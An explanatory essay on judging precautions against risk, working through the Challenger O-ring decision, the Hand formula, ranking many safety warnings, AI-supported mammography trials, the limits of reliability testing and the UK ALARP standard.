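In 1984 and 1985, the main suspected causes of O-ring damage were the putty in the joints and a preflight leak check that NASA had strengthened as a precaution. Technicians did the check by pumping air into the space between the two O-rings. From February 1984 they used 200 pounds per square inch in the field joints instead of 50 or 100, because putty could hide a bad seal at lower pressures. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the primary ring. The Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight table lists field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen. Mulloy agreed in his testimony that the leak check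 could cause the problem he was worried about.

Temperature got less attention. In August 1985, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that flying was safe as long as the joints passed the 200-pound leak check, among other conditions. A presentation to Marshall the next month didn't mention temperature.

In February 1985, after the cold January flight, Thiokol told Marshall that cold made gas more likely to get past the seals. Its engineers then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to see how quickly the rubber would follow. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol reported these results to Marshall in August, more than five months before the accident.

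On January 27, the eve of the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues made one recommendation about that launch, and it concerned temperature. They did not raise the cold as one item in a list with putty, leak checks, turbine blades and brakes. The objection would be fair against a critic who picked the cold out of the files in February 1986, after the disaster, but the engineers had identified it beforehand.

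Their evidence probably looks stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the data were not totally conclusive, but that some of them pointed in the wrong direction and the launch would be far outside the company's experience. The people on the call also looked only at the flights with field joint damage, an error that is easy to see now. Those seven flights had temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had field joint damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

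Anyone in the room could have made that comparison, because NASA already had the figures. Statisticians later analysed the 23 earlier flights with data. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F.

The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the audit, shows where numbers like these come from. It breaks the disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each one given the step before. Only the first step varied clearly with temperature in the flight records. The chance *p* that a primary ring erodes at temperature *t* (in °F, with the 200-pound leak check) is

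ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17 × *t*

The first column below follows the Council's worked example. The other two apply the same formula to the temperature Thiokol's engineers asked for and to 60°F.

| Step | 31°F | 53°F | 60°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary ring erodes | 95% | 33% | 13% |
| If so, gas gets past it | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| If so, gas erodes the backup ring | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| If so, the backup fails (assumed) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
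| At least one of the six field joints fails | 11% | 4% | 1.6% |

The 25% is a guess, since no backup ring had ever failed in flight. If Boisjoly's "jump ball" means a chance of one in two, the risk at 31°F comes to about 22%. The estimate also extrapolates to 22 degrees below the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. With the 25% held fixed, the Council's 90% interval for the risk at 31°F runs from about 1% to about 12%. The Council offered the calculation only to illustrate the method, and it already knew which variable had mattered. It did test the rival explanation, leak-check pressure, and found no clear effect on erosion in the field joints after allowing for temperature.

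A careful analyst on January 27 could have seen that the risk was likely to be several times higher than on a mild day. That was enough to decide whether to wait, even though the analyst could not have known that the joint would fail and would probably have expected the shuttle to survive.

### Feynman and Vaughan on the accepted damage

Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought the managers had been fooling themselves for years. In his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

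The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' view. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that somewhat better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

The 24 successful flights NASA pointed to were weak evidence that the risk was as low as its managers claimed. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the whole record should have raised the odds in favour of the managers' lower figure by a factor of less than 1.3.

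Feynman was especially scornful of how officials described the damaged seals. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. The bridge's design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint, and it could easily be worse next time.

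The sociologist Diane Vaughan judged the people involved less harshly in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers studied it, found a reason to think the damage tolerable, and treated that amount as normal from then on. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the managers followed the procedures they had, saw each step as reasonable given the one before, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

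The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over blame. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. He told the Rogers Commission that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. If the most determined opponent of the launch accepted the joint in mild weather, the danger can't have been as plain as it looks now. But several people inside the process never came to see the damage as normal. Robert Ebeling, the manager who wrote "HELP!", believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals.

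Feynman's account is more useful for judging the price because it contains a rule NASA could have followed without knowing the future. Under that rule, when a part behaves in a way its design did not allow for, NASA would treat that as a warning until someone could explain it, even if the flight landed safely. Feynman didn't say what the rule would cost. It would also have applied to the cracked turbine blades, where he found the same gradual loosening of standards, and strict enforcement might have grounded the fleet for much of 1985.

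### What each precaution would have cost

NASA could not have fixed every critical item. After the accident it stopped flying, gave safety far more staff and attention, and worked through its list of mandatory changes. Two years later the shuttle still had not flown again, and the National Research Council noted that it would return to service with more Criticality 1 and 1R items than before, all of them under waivers. Some parts of a spacecraft will always be able to kill the crew if they fail. Yudkowsky is right about this, and the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 does not change it.

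Redesigning the one joint is harder to price. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that engineers had recognised the problem early enough for NASA to design and build new joints before January 1986. It blamed years of poor technical decisions more than the failure to pass on the engineers' warning, and criticised NASA for continuing to fly during a 27-month repair plan. That judgement benefits from hindsight and leaves open which of the shuttle's other problems should have waited. But the first objections from Marshall came in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, when a change would have been much less disruptive.

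Postponing the launch would have cost little. NASA had already called off an attempt on January 27 because of crosswinds and was ready to try again a day later, so it could tolerate short delays. By the table's figures, waiting for 53°F would have cut the risk from 11% to 4%. The wait was worth it if it cost less than 7% of the value of an orbiter and seven lives. Even if the true reduction was only one percentage point, a wait of some days would probably have been worth the cost.

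It also passes when judged as a general policy, as Yudkowsky argues it must be. A rule against launching with O-rings below 53°F would not have delayed any of the 24 earlier flights, partly because the engineers chose the coldest O-ring temperature on record as their limit. But three of those flights launched in January or early February, at 53, 57 and 58°F, so Mulloy's fear of waiting until April looks exaggerated. A 60°F limit would have delayed only those three.

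Waiting would probably have saved this crew, but it would not have repaired the joint. A risk of 2% or even 1% per flight is very high for a vehicle that NASA hoped to launch 24 times a year.

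## Why can no budget prevent every foreseeable mistake?

The case for postponing Challenger's launch rests on one comparison: a delay of a few days would have cost less than the risk it removed. Anyone who receives a warning can make the same comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will follow if nobody acts, *L* the loss that acting would then prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. A person who ignores the warning loses *p* × *L* on average, and a person who acts pays *C* for certain. Acting is the better choice when

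*p* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold for action:

*p* > *C* / *L*

For the family with the January pipes, *C* is £80 and *L* is about £4,500, which is the £5,000 of damage less a tenth because plumbers sometimes miss a section. Dividing *C* by *L* gives about 1 in 56, so the family should call the plumber when the chance of a burst is higher than that. The Duluth jurors' 10% threshold came from the same calculation, $100,000 divided by $1 million. When nobody can tell a set of warnings apart, the best estimate of *p* for each is the base rate.

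Using this rule requires only a fair idea of which side of the threshold *p* lies on, not its exact value. If the family's estimates for a mild week run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, it can leave the pipes alone without refining the estimate. If they run from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, it should look at the forecast. The National Research Council gave NASA similar advice in 1988. When all the plausible failure rates are low enough, the remaining uncertainty matters little. When they straddle the threshold, engineers need new tests, because the estimate already includes what the experts know.

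Because the rule compares averages, ruinous losses need separate treatment.

### The barge with nobody aboard

American negligence law has a well-known version of this rule, from a dispute over a cargo of flour. In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a pier in New York Harbor with five others tied up outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two of its men checked the Anna C's lines and cast off a rope that was in the way. Soon all six barges drifted off. The Anna C ran into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

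In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of a loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

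Hand put no numbers into his formula. He considered conditions in the harbour, where the January days were short and wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges, probably in haste. But he also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether the same applied at night. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand was judging a general policy, since an owner could have kept a man aboard every working day in a crowded harbour without knowing which day he would be needed.

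A lawsuit still makes it easy to judge precautions in hindsight. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) quotes Bruce Chapman as saying that a plaintiff must show that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury, and then that it was reasonable to require it. The plaintiff chooses the precaution after the accident, so a competent lawyer can usually find one. The court doesn't consider the cost of taking it on all the days when nothing happened until it decides whether requiring it was reasonable. By then the jurors know about the accident, and the Duluth experiment suggests that this will raise their estimate of *P*.

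Perry (2024) criticises the formula because courts and economists usually include in *B* what a precaution costs the person who takes it, but not the harm it may do to other people. For example, a haulier who splits one dangerous load into three makes any single crash less severe but puts three lorries on the road. If *C* is the cost to the person taking the precaution and *H* is the expected harm to others, the precaution is worth taking only when *p* × *L* is greater than *C* + *H*, which may not be the case even if *C* is small.

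Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* objects instead that the formula lets people impose reasonable risks on others without paying for the harm. This objection concerns who should pay and doesn't change which precautions are worthwhile.

### Two thousand warnings

A hypothetical chemical company has 2,000 open safety warnings. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a disaster that would cost £3 billion, and the company can remove each danger for £5 million.

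A £5 million fix is worth making only if the chance of the £3 billion loss it would prevent is above 1 in 600, and for every warning the chance is well below that. Each fix would prevent an expected loss of only £1.5 million, so on these numbers the company should not make any of them. Making them all would cost £10 billion and prevent an expected loss of £3 billion.

The company will probably have a disaster anyway. If the warnings are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If one happens, investigators will find the memo about the part that failed and compare a £5 million fix with a £3 billion loss. The company will look grossly negligent, although nothing in its files distinguished that memo from the other 1,999. Spending the £1 billion it can afford would fix 200 of the dangers and lower the chance of a disaster only from 63% to 59%.

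The example's weak point is its assumption that all the warnings are equally likely to come true. Suppose instead that 50 of them account for 90% of the risk, and that the company's engineers can work out which 50.

| Warnings | Chance of disaster from each | Cost of fixing the group | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000, if equally risky | 1 in 2,000 | £10 billion | £3 billion |
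| The riskiest 50 | 1 in 56 | £250 million | £2.7 billion |
| The other 1,950 | 1 in 19,500 | £9.75 billion | £0.3 billion |

The total risk is the same as before, but the company should now fix the 50 and leave the rest. That would cut the chance of a disaster from about 63% to just under 10%, for a fortieth of the price of fixing everything. Critics would be right to fault the company if it fixed nothing and one of the 50 then caused a disaster, but not if it fixed the 50 and one of the other 1,950 caused a disaster, even though the missed fix would look just as cheap.

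Ranking warnings is itself a precaution that costs money. But fixing the 50 leaves the company £2.45 billion better off on average, so it could spend up to £1.2 million examining each of its 2,000 warnings and still gain overall. An organisation that says it had too many warnings to act on should therefore be able to show that it tried to rank them.

Real risks can be even more lopsided than this. According to the National Research Council, analysts of a modern nuclear power plant typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt the core. Only 20 to 50 of these contribute significantly to the risk, and five to ten, few enough for engineers to study exhaustively, account for 90% of it. The Council gave these figures only as a passing illustration, and they come from models, which include only the sequences somebody thought of and rank them using estimated probabilities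 that may be wrong.

People at NASA told the Council that the agency had decided against numerical probability analysis early in the Apollo programme, and the reluctance persisted. But in 1987 NASA planned to have each shuttle project manager list the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. The Council was uneasy because the work would run alongside preparations for the next flight and might not affect them.

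The Council also suggested that NASA could reasonably drop any failure scenario that contributed less than 0.01% of the total risk. This would save a lot of work, but small risks can add up. In the invented example, each of the 1,950 lesser warnings carries about 0.005% of the risk, so the cut-off would drop all of them, even though together they carry 10%. Anyone who uses such a cut-off should also check the combined risk of everything it drops.

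### Misses and false alarms

In practice the company's engineers could not pick out exactly the right 50. They would score each warning by how dangerous it seemed and act on those above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would reduce misses but add false alarms. To guarantee no misses, the company would have to set the cut-off so low that it acted on every warning.

The last few misses are usually the most expensive to eliminate. Suppose a shortlist of 200 warnings would include 45 of the dangerous 50, and the engineers would need a shortlist of 550 to include them all. Fixing the 200 costs £1 billion and prevents an expected loss of about £2.45 billion. Fixing the 550 costs £2.75 billion and prevents about £2.78 billion. The additional 350 fixes cost £1.75 billion and prevent only about £0.32 billion. A manager who looked only at the totals might still approve the longer list, because it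 prevents slightly more than it costs. The company should stop at 200 and accept that five serious dangers will remain.

A better detector eases this tradeoff because it separates dangerous cases from harmless ones more clearly. A Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening shows how much this can help. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

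*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the women recalled for further tests. The false alarms in the table are recalled women who did not have cancer. The figures for missed cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

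| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers missed at screening | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports in the final results that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Part of the gain probably came from ranking, since the radiologists spent less time on mammograms unlikely to show cancer.

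The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. The difference between 82 and 93 missed cancers could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two rates at 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference of 11 is also much smaller than the 76 extra cancers found. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, but some might never have caused harm. Treating those would be a false alarm in the sense used here, and we can't tell from the table how many there were. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

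Some new detectors find more cases but also raise more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them, but it correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%. That is roughly five additional false alarms for each additional cancer found, which may well be worthwhile, but someone has to make that judgment. When the researchers tried the system at 12 sites, its cut-off needed resetting because the new cases differed from the old ones.

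### Missing a train now and then

If the best policy leaves some misses, a record with none may be a sign of too much caution. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into a rule of thumb that when a decision lies along a spectrum, people should choose a point where they think they could be wrong in either direction.

His example is how early to arrive for a train. Suppose missing it is as bad as waiting 100 minutes at the station. The first two columns below are his. The third is the minutes spent waiting plus 100 times the chance of missing the train.

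| Minutes of margin | Chance of missing the train | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51 |
| 3 | 15% | 18 |
| 5 | 5% | 10 |
| 6 | 3% | 9 |
| 7 | 2% | 9 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 15.1 |

Another minute of margin is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of missing the train by more than one percentage point. This threshold is *C* / *L* again, where *C* is the extra minute and *L* is the 100 minutes lost by missing the train. The best margin is six or seven minutes, and a traveller who allows that much will miss 2% or 3% of trains. One who allows 15 minutes will hardly ever miss a train but will lose about six more minutes per trip on average.

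The table also shows why the rule works. Near the best point the costs barely change, so being a minute or two off does little harm, but they rise faster further away. Someone who is certain of having left enough time has probably gone well past the best point.

People often apply the same idea to track records, as in "If you've never missed a flight, you're spending too much time in airports." Cotton-Barratt warns that this can mislead. The record may be too short, since a traveller who allows six minutes still has a 54% chance of catching 20 trains in a row. The best choice may be an extreme, as with armed robberies, where the best number to commit is zero. There may also be only a few options, such as three bicycle locks at £5, £20 and £50.

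He adds that the rule does not mean making both kinds of error equally likely. A person travelling to a job interview should take a much earlier train, because missing the interview is far worse than waiting. If missing the train were as bad as waiting 100,000 minutes, arriving another minute early would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the chance of missing it by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. A traveller who followed that policy could easily go a lifetime without missing a train. Similarly, a nuclear operator that has never had a meltdown is not necessarily too careful, but one that has never had a false alarm is very likely ignoring warnings it should act on.

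### Failures that come in pairs

All of this assumes that the organisation has a list of its dangers and a rough probability for each. Spending more can lengthen the list and improve the estimates, but it cannot make the list complete for a complicated machine.

One reason is that parts fail in combination. The National Research Council found that NASA's safety analyses concentrated on single failures and largely neglected cases in which several things go wrong together in different parts of the shuttle. The 2,369 most critical items on the shuttle before the Challenger accident make

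2,369 × 2,368 ÷ 2 = 2,804,896

possible pairs. If an engineer spent an hour on each pair, checking them all would take about 1,400 years of full-time work. There are also about 2.2 billion possible groups of three. A machine with twice as many critical parts has about four times as many pairs, so the work grows much faster than the machine.

Most pairs are harmless, and engineers can avoid checking each one by starting from the disaster and working backwards, asking which failures would have to coincide to cause it. The Council recommended that NASA analyse the whole shuttle from the top down in this way, to find gaps between the separate studies of its parts. This makes the problem much more manageable, but it can find only combinations consistent with the analysts' understanding of how the machine works.

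Counting pairs on the official list understates the number of ways the shuttle could fail, because NASA's analysis of how parts could fail had large gaps. It did not consider software or human error as causes, and it left out the shuttle's main structure, which NASA believed had an adequate margin of strength. By the time of the accident, technicians were also regularly taking parts from one shuttle to use in another, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. NASA's analyses did not treat this as a possible cause of failure either.

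### A million years of testing

The other difficulty is showing that a failure is as rare as people hope. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

Under the "rule of three", after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon whose last 300 patients all survived has shown only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

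The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger look like even weaker evidence of safety by this standard. The exact version of the formula gives an upper limit of about 12% for the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that putting the upper limit into the rule for acting on warnings, as a precaution, can backfire. They argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose each of the chemical company's 2,000 suspect parts has run 1,000 times without trouble. The upper limit for every part is then 3 in 1,000, above the threshold of 1 in 600, so the company would conclude that it should spend £10 billion fixing everything.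 It also could no longer rank the parts, because they would all have the same number. A better estimate would combine the clean record with whatever else the engineers know about each part.

For software that controls aircraft or reactors, the required failure rates are so low that testing cannot confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

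Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid the wait, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on about 1 input in 1,300 after programmers had removed six bugs. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 360 trillion. If the program kept improving at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the five other programs in the experiment, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

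Faster testing helps only with slow systems. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes little more than a year. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testers have hardly any idle time to skip.

A wealthy customer could instead pay three teams to write the program separately. If each version fails once in 1,000 missions, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion missions. But the failures may not be independent, because the teams may all make mistakes on the same hard part of the problem. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could rule this out at such low failure rates.

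Other specialists largely agree about the limits of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

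A NASA page that Butler oversaw concludes that developers of such software have no choice but to use formal methods, which means specifying and checking a program mathematically. A proof can cover every possible input without anyone waiting for a failure, so it avoids the problem of testing time. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, so if the engineers specified the wrong behaviour, the program will reliably produce it.

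## How do safety engineers decide that a risk is low enough?

Neither testing nor proof can reduce the risk of a complicated machine to zero, so someone has to decide when to stop adding precautions. The British rule for deciding this comes from a lawsuit against the National Coal Board, brought by the widow of a man named Edwards, who died when a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed on him. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of the case from the government of Barbados, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive.

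In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which the Board lost, Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Owners may leave out a precaution only if they can show "a gross disproportion between them".

Learned Hand had compared the same two quantities in the barge case two years earlier, but Asquith tilted the scale towards safety. Let *F* be the number of times by which the cost must exceed the benefit before the disproportion is gross. The owner must then take the precaution unless

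*C* > *F* × *p* × *L*

This lowers the threshold for action from *C* / *L* to *C* / (*F* × *L*). If the rule applied to the family with the January pipes and *F* were 2, the family would have to pay the plumber £80 to prevent an expected loss of £45, because £80 is less than 2 × £45, or £90.

Safety engineers consider a risk low enough when it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard they call ALARP. The standard is central to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces in British workplaces.

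### Three bands of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. The limits between the bands are guidelines, which HSE first set out for nuclear power stations.

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, except in unusual cases |
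| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure is partly political, because it comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk barely tolerable after improvements.

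HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and 1 in 21,400 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most hazardous work therefore falls in the middle band, where the ALARP test determines how much more an employer has to do.

Employers follow good practice, meaning precautions that HSE already recognises as meeting the law, so they seldom need to calculate anything. A machine with dangerous moving parts needs a guard even if it runs for only a minute, and the owner cannot argue that an accident in that minute is unlikely. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the practice weighed its cost against the risk. Good practice is a general policy of the kind Yudkowsky asked for, since people settle it before the next accident and apply it to every similar machine.

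Calculation becomes useful when a situation is new or complicated. HSE has no formula for *F*, but it has rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They suggest a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

For the hypothetical chemical company with 2,000 equally risky warnings, each fix costs 3.3 times its benefit. If all the losses were deaths and injuries, a factor of 3 would let the company leave every warning unaddressed, while a factor of 10 would require it to spend £10 billion to prevent £3 billion of harm. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve this conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would approve a precaution only if its benefit at least equalled its cost.

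HSE does not accept an employer's inability to afford a precaution as a reason for leaving it out. Having 2,000 warnings and only enough money to act on 200 may be a fair answer to someone judging the company in hindsight, but under ALARP the company would have to show that the cost of each of the other 1,800 fixes was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### What preventing a death is worth

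To compare a safety measure's benefit with its cost, analysts use a value of preventing a fatality. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death. HSE used a value of about £1 million in 2001 and doubled it for deaths from cancer.

The current figure, in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this is for the loss of life itself, and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. The railways use their own value, which was £2,467,000 for 2024 and has since changed. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, several times the British figures, so it might easily justify a precaution that would fail the test in Britain.

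### An explosion that would kill 20 people

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach, gives the example of a chemical plant with a life of 25 years that could explode, killing 20 people, seriously injuring 40 and slightly injuring 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year.

Even a worker who was always on site, and certain to die in the explosion, would face a yearly risk from it of only 1 in 100,000. That is in the tolerable band, so the plant may operate, but its owner has to look for further precautions. The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is

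20 × 1/100,000 × 25 = 0.005

At £2,264,000 per death, preventing the expected 0.005 deaths is worth £11,320. Preventing the injuries adds about £520, based on the closest categories in HSE's current list. Removing the danger completely is therefore worth about £11,800.

Suppose the owner is considering two measures. An automatic shutdown system would prevent nine in ten explosions, and a blast enclosure would protect everyone from the rest.

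| | Shutdown system | Blast enclosure, added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £60,000 | £500,000 |
| Value of the harm prevented | £10,700 | £1,200 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 5.6 | about 420 |
| Cost per death prevented | £13 million | £1 billion |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject both the shutdown system and the enclosure. The checklist suggests a factor of up to 10 for an explosion this serious, so the owner must install the shutdown system but may leave out the enclosure.

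The estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be badly wrong, so the owner should vary it and see whether the answer changes. The enclosure would become reasonably practicable only if explosions were more than 40 times as likely as the analysts thought. The answer would be less certain if the shutdown system cost £200,000. It would then cost 19 times its benefit, but the inputs to such a calculation can easily be wrong by a factor of three, which could bring the ratio below 10. UKOPA's checklist does not treat such a result as compelling evidence against a measure.

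If the plant did explode despite the shutdown system, the rejected enclosure would look cheap in hindsight. Even HSE can make the mistake of weighing a precaution against the size of a disaster without considering its probability. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, but gives no probability for the explosion. If the probability were 1 in 100,000 a year for 25 years, preventing those deaths would be worth about £85,000, and even ten times that is less than £1 million.

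### Investigators who don't consider the price

After an accident on Britain's railways, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommends improvements. It does not have to consider their cost, according to a 2025 report by the consultants Arup for Network Rail, which owns most of the track, and the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates safety. The company that receives a recommendation then considers the cost and decides whether the improvement is reasonably practicable.

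*Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes three such decisions. After two trains collided near Salisbury, investigators asked Network Rail to reconsider upgrading equipment that helps to stop trains from passing red signals. Network Rail decided that the upgrades were not reasonably practicable and would not have dealt with the poor grip between wheels and rails that the investigation found. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, it accepted recommendations about managing trackside vegetation because the safety benefit was greater than the cost.

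The division of labour makes sense because investigators can look for every possible remedy without ruling any out too early, but it relies on the companies to assess those remedies properly. Arup heard that Network Rail rarely used numerical cost-benefit analysis to test whether a measure was reasonably practicable, except at level crossings. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) found that most rail companies tested their decisions in some way, but not consistently. Transport for London and ScotRail used a factor of 3, while few other operators had a usual figure. Network Rail has since introduced a standard tool, which it used for all three decisions.

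Considering the cost of a precaution can also lead to a better one. Greater Anglia, a train operator, had planned to lengthen platforms and move signals for its new, longer trains at a cost of about £20 million. When the estimate rose well above that, the company made more use of software that opens only the doors next to a platform.

### Designs that fail safely

After reducing the chance of a failure as far as practicable, engineers can still make the failure less harmful. A *fail-safe* design goes to a safe state when something breaks. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if the air pipe leaks or the train splits in two, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction.

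Such designs accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. A leaking pipe will sometimes stop a train that was in no danger and delay its passengers. The method also needs a safe state to fall back on, which not every machine has. A train can stop where it is, but nobody could shut down the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters after ignition. An airliner can't stop in flight either, so aircraft designers provide duplicate systems instead.

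Software companies often use a *staged release*. They send a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watch for problems, and then extend it to 10%, 50% and everyone else. Suppose a service has a million users and a new version destroys the files of 1 user in 200. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 5,000 people. Releasing it to 1% first would harm about 50, and the engineers could then withdraw the new version.

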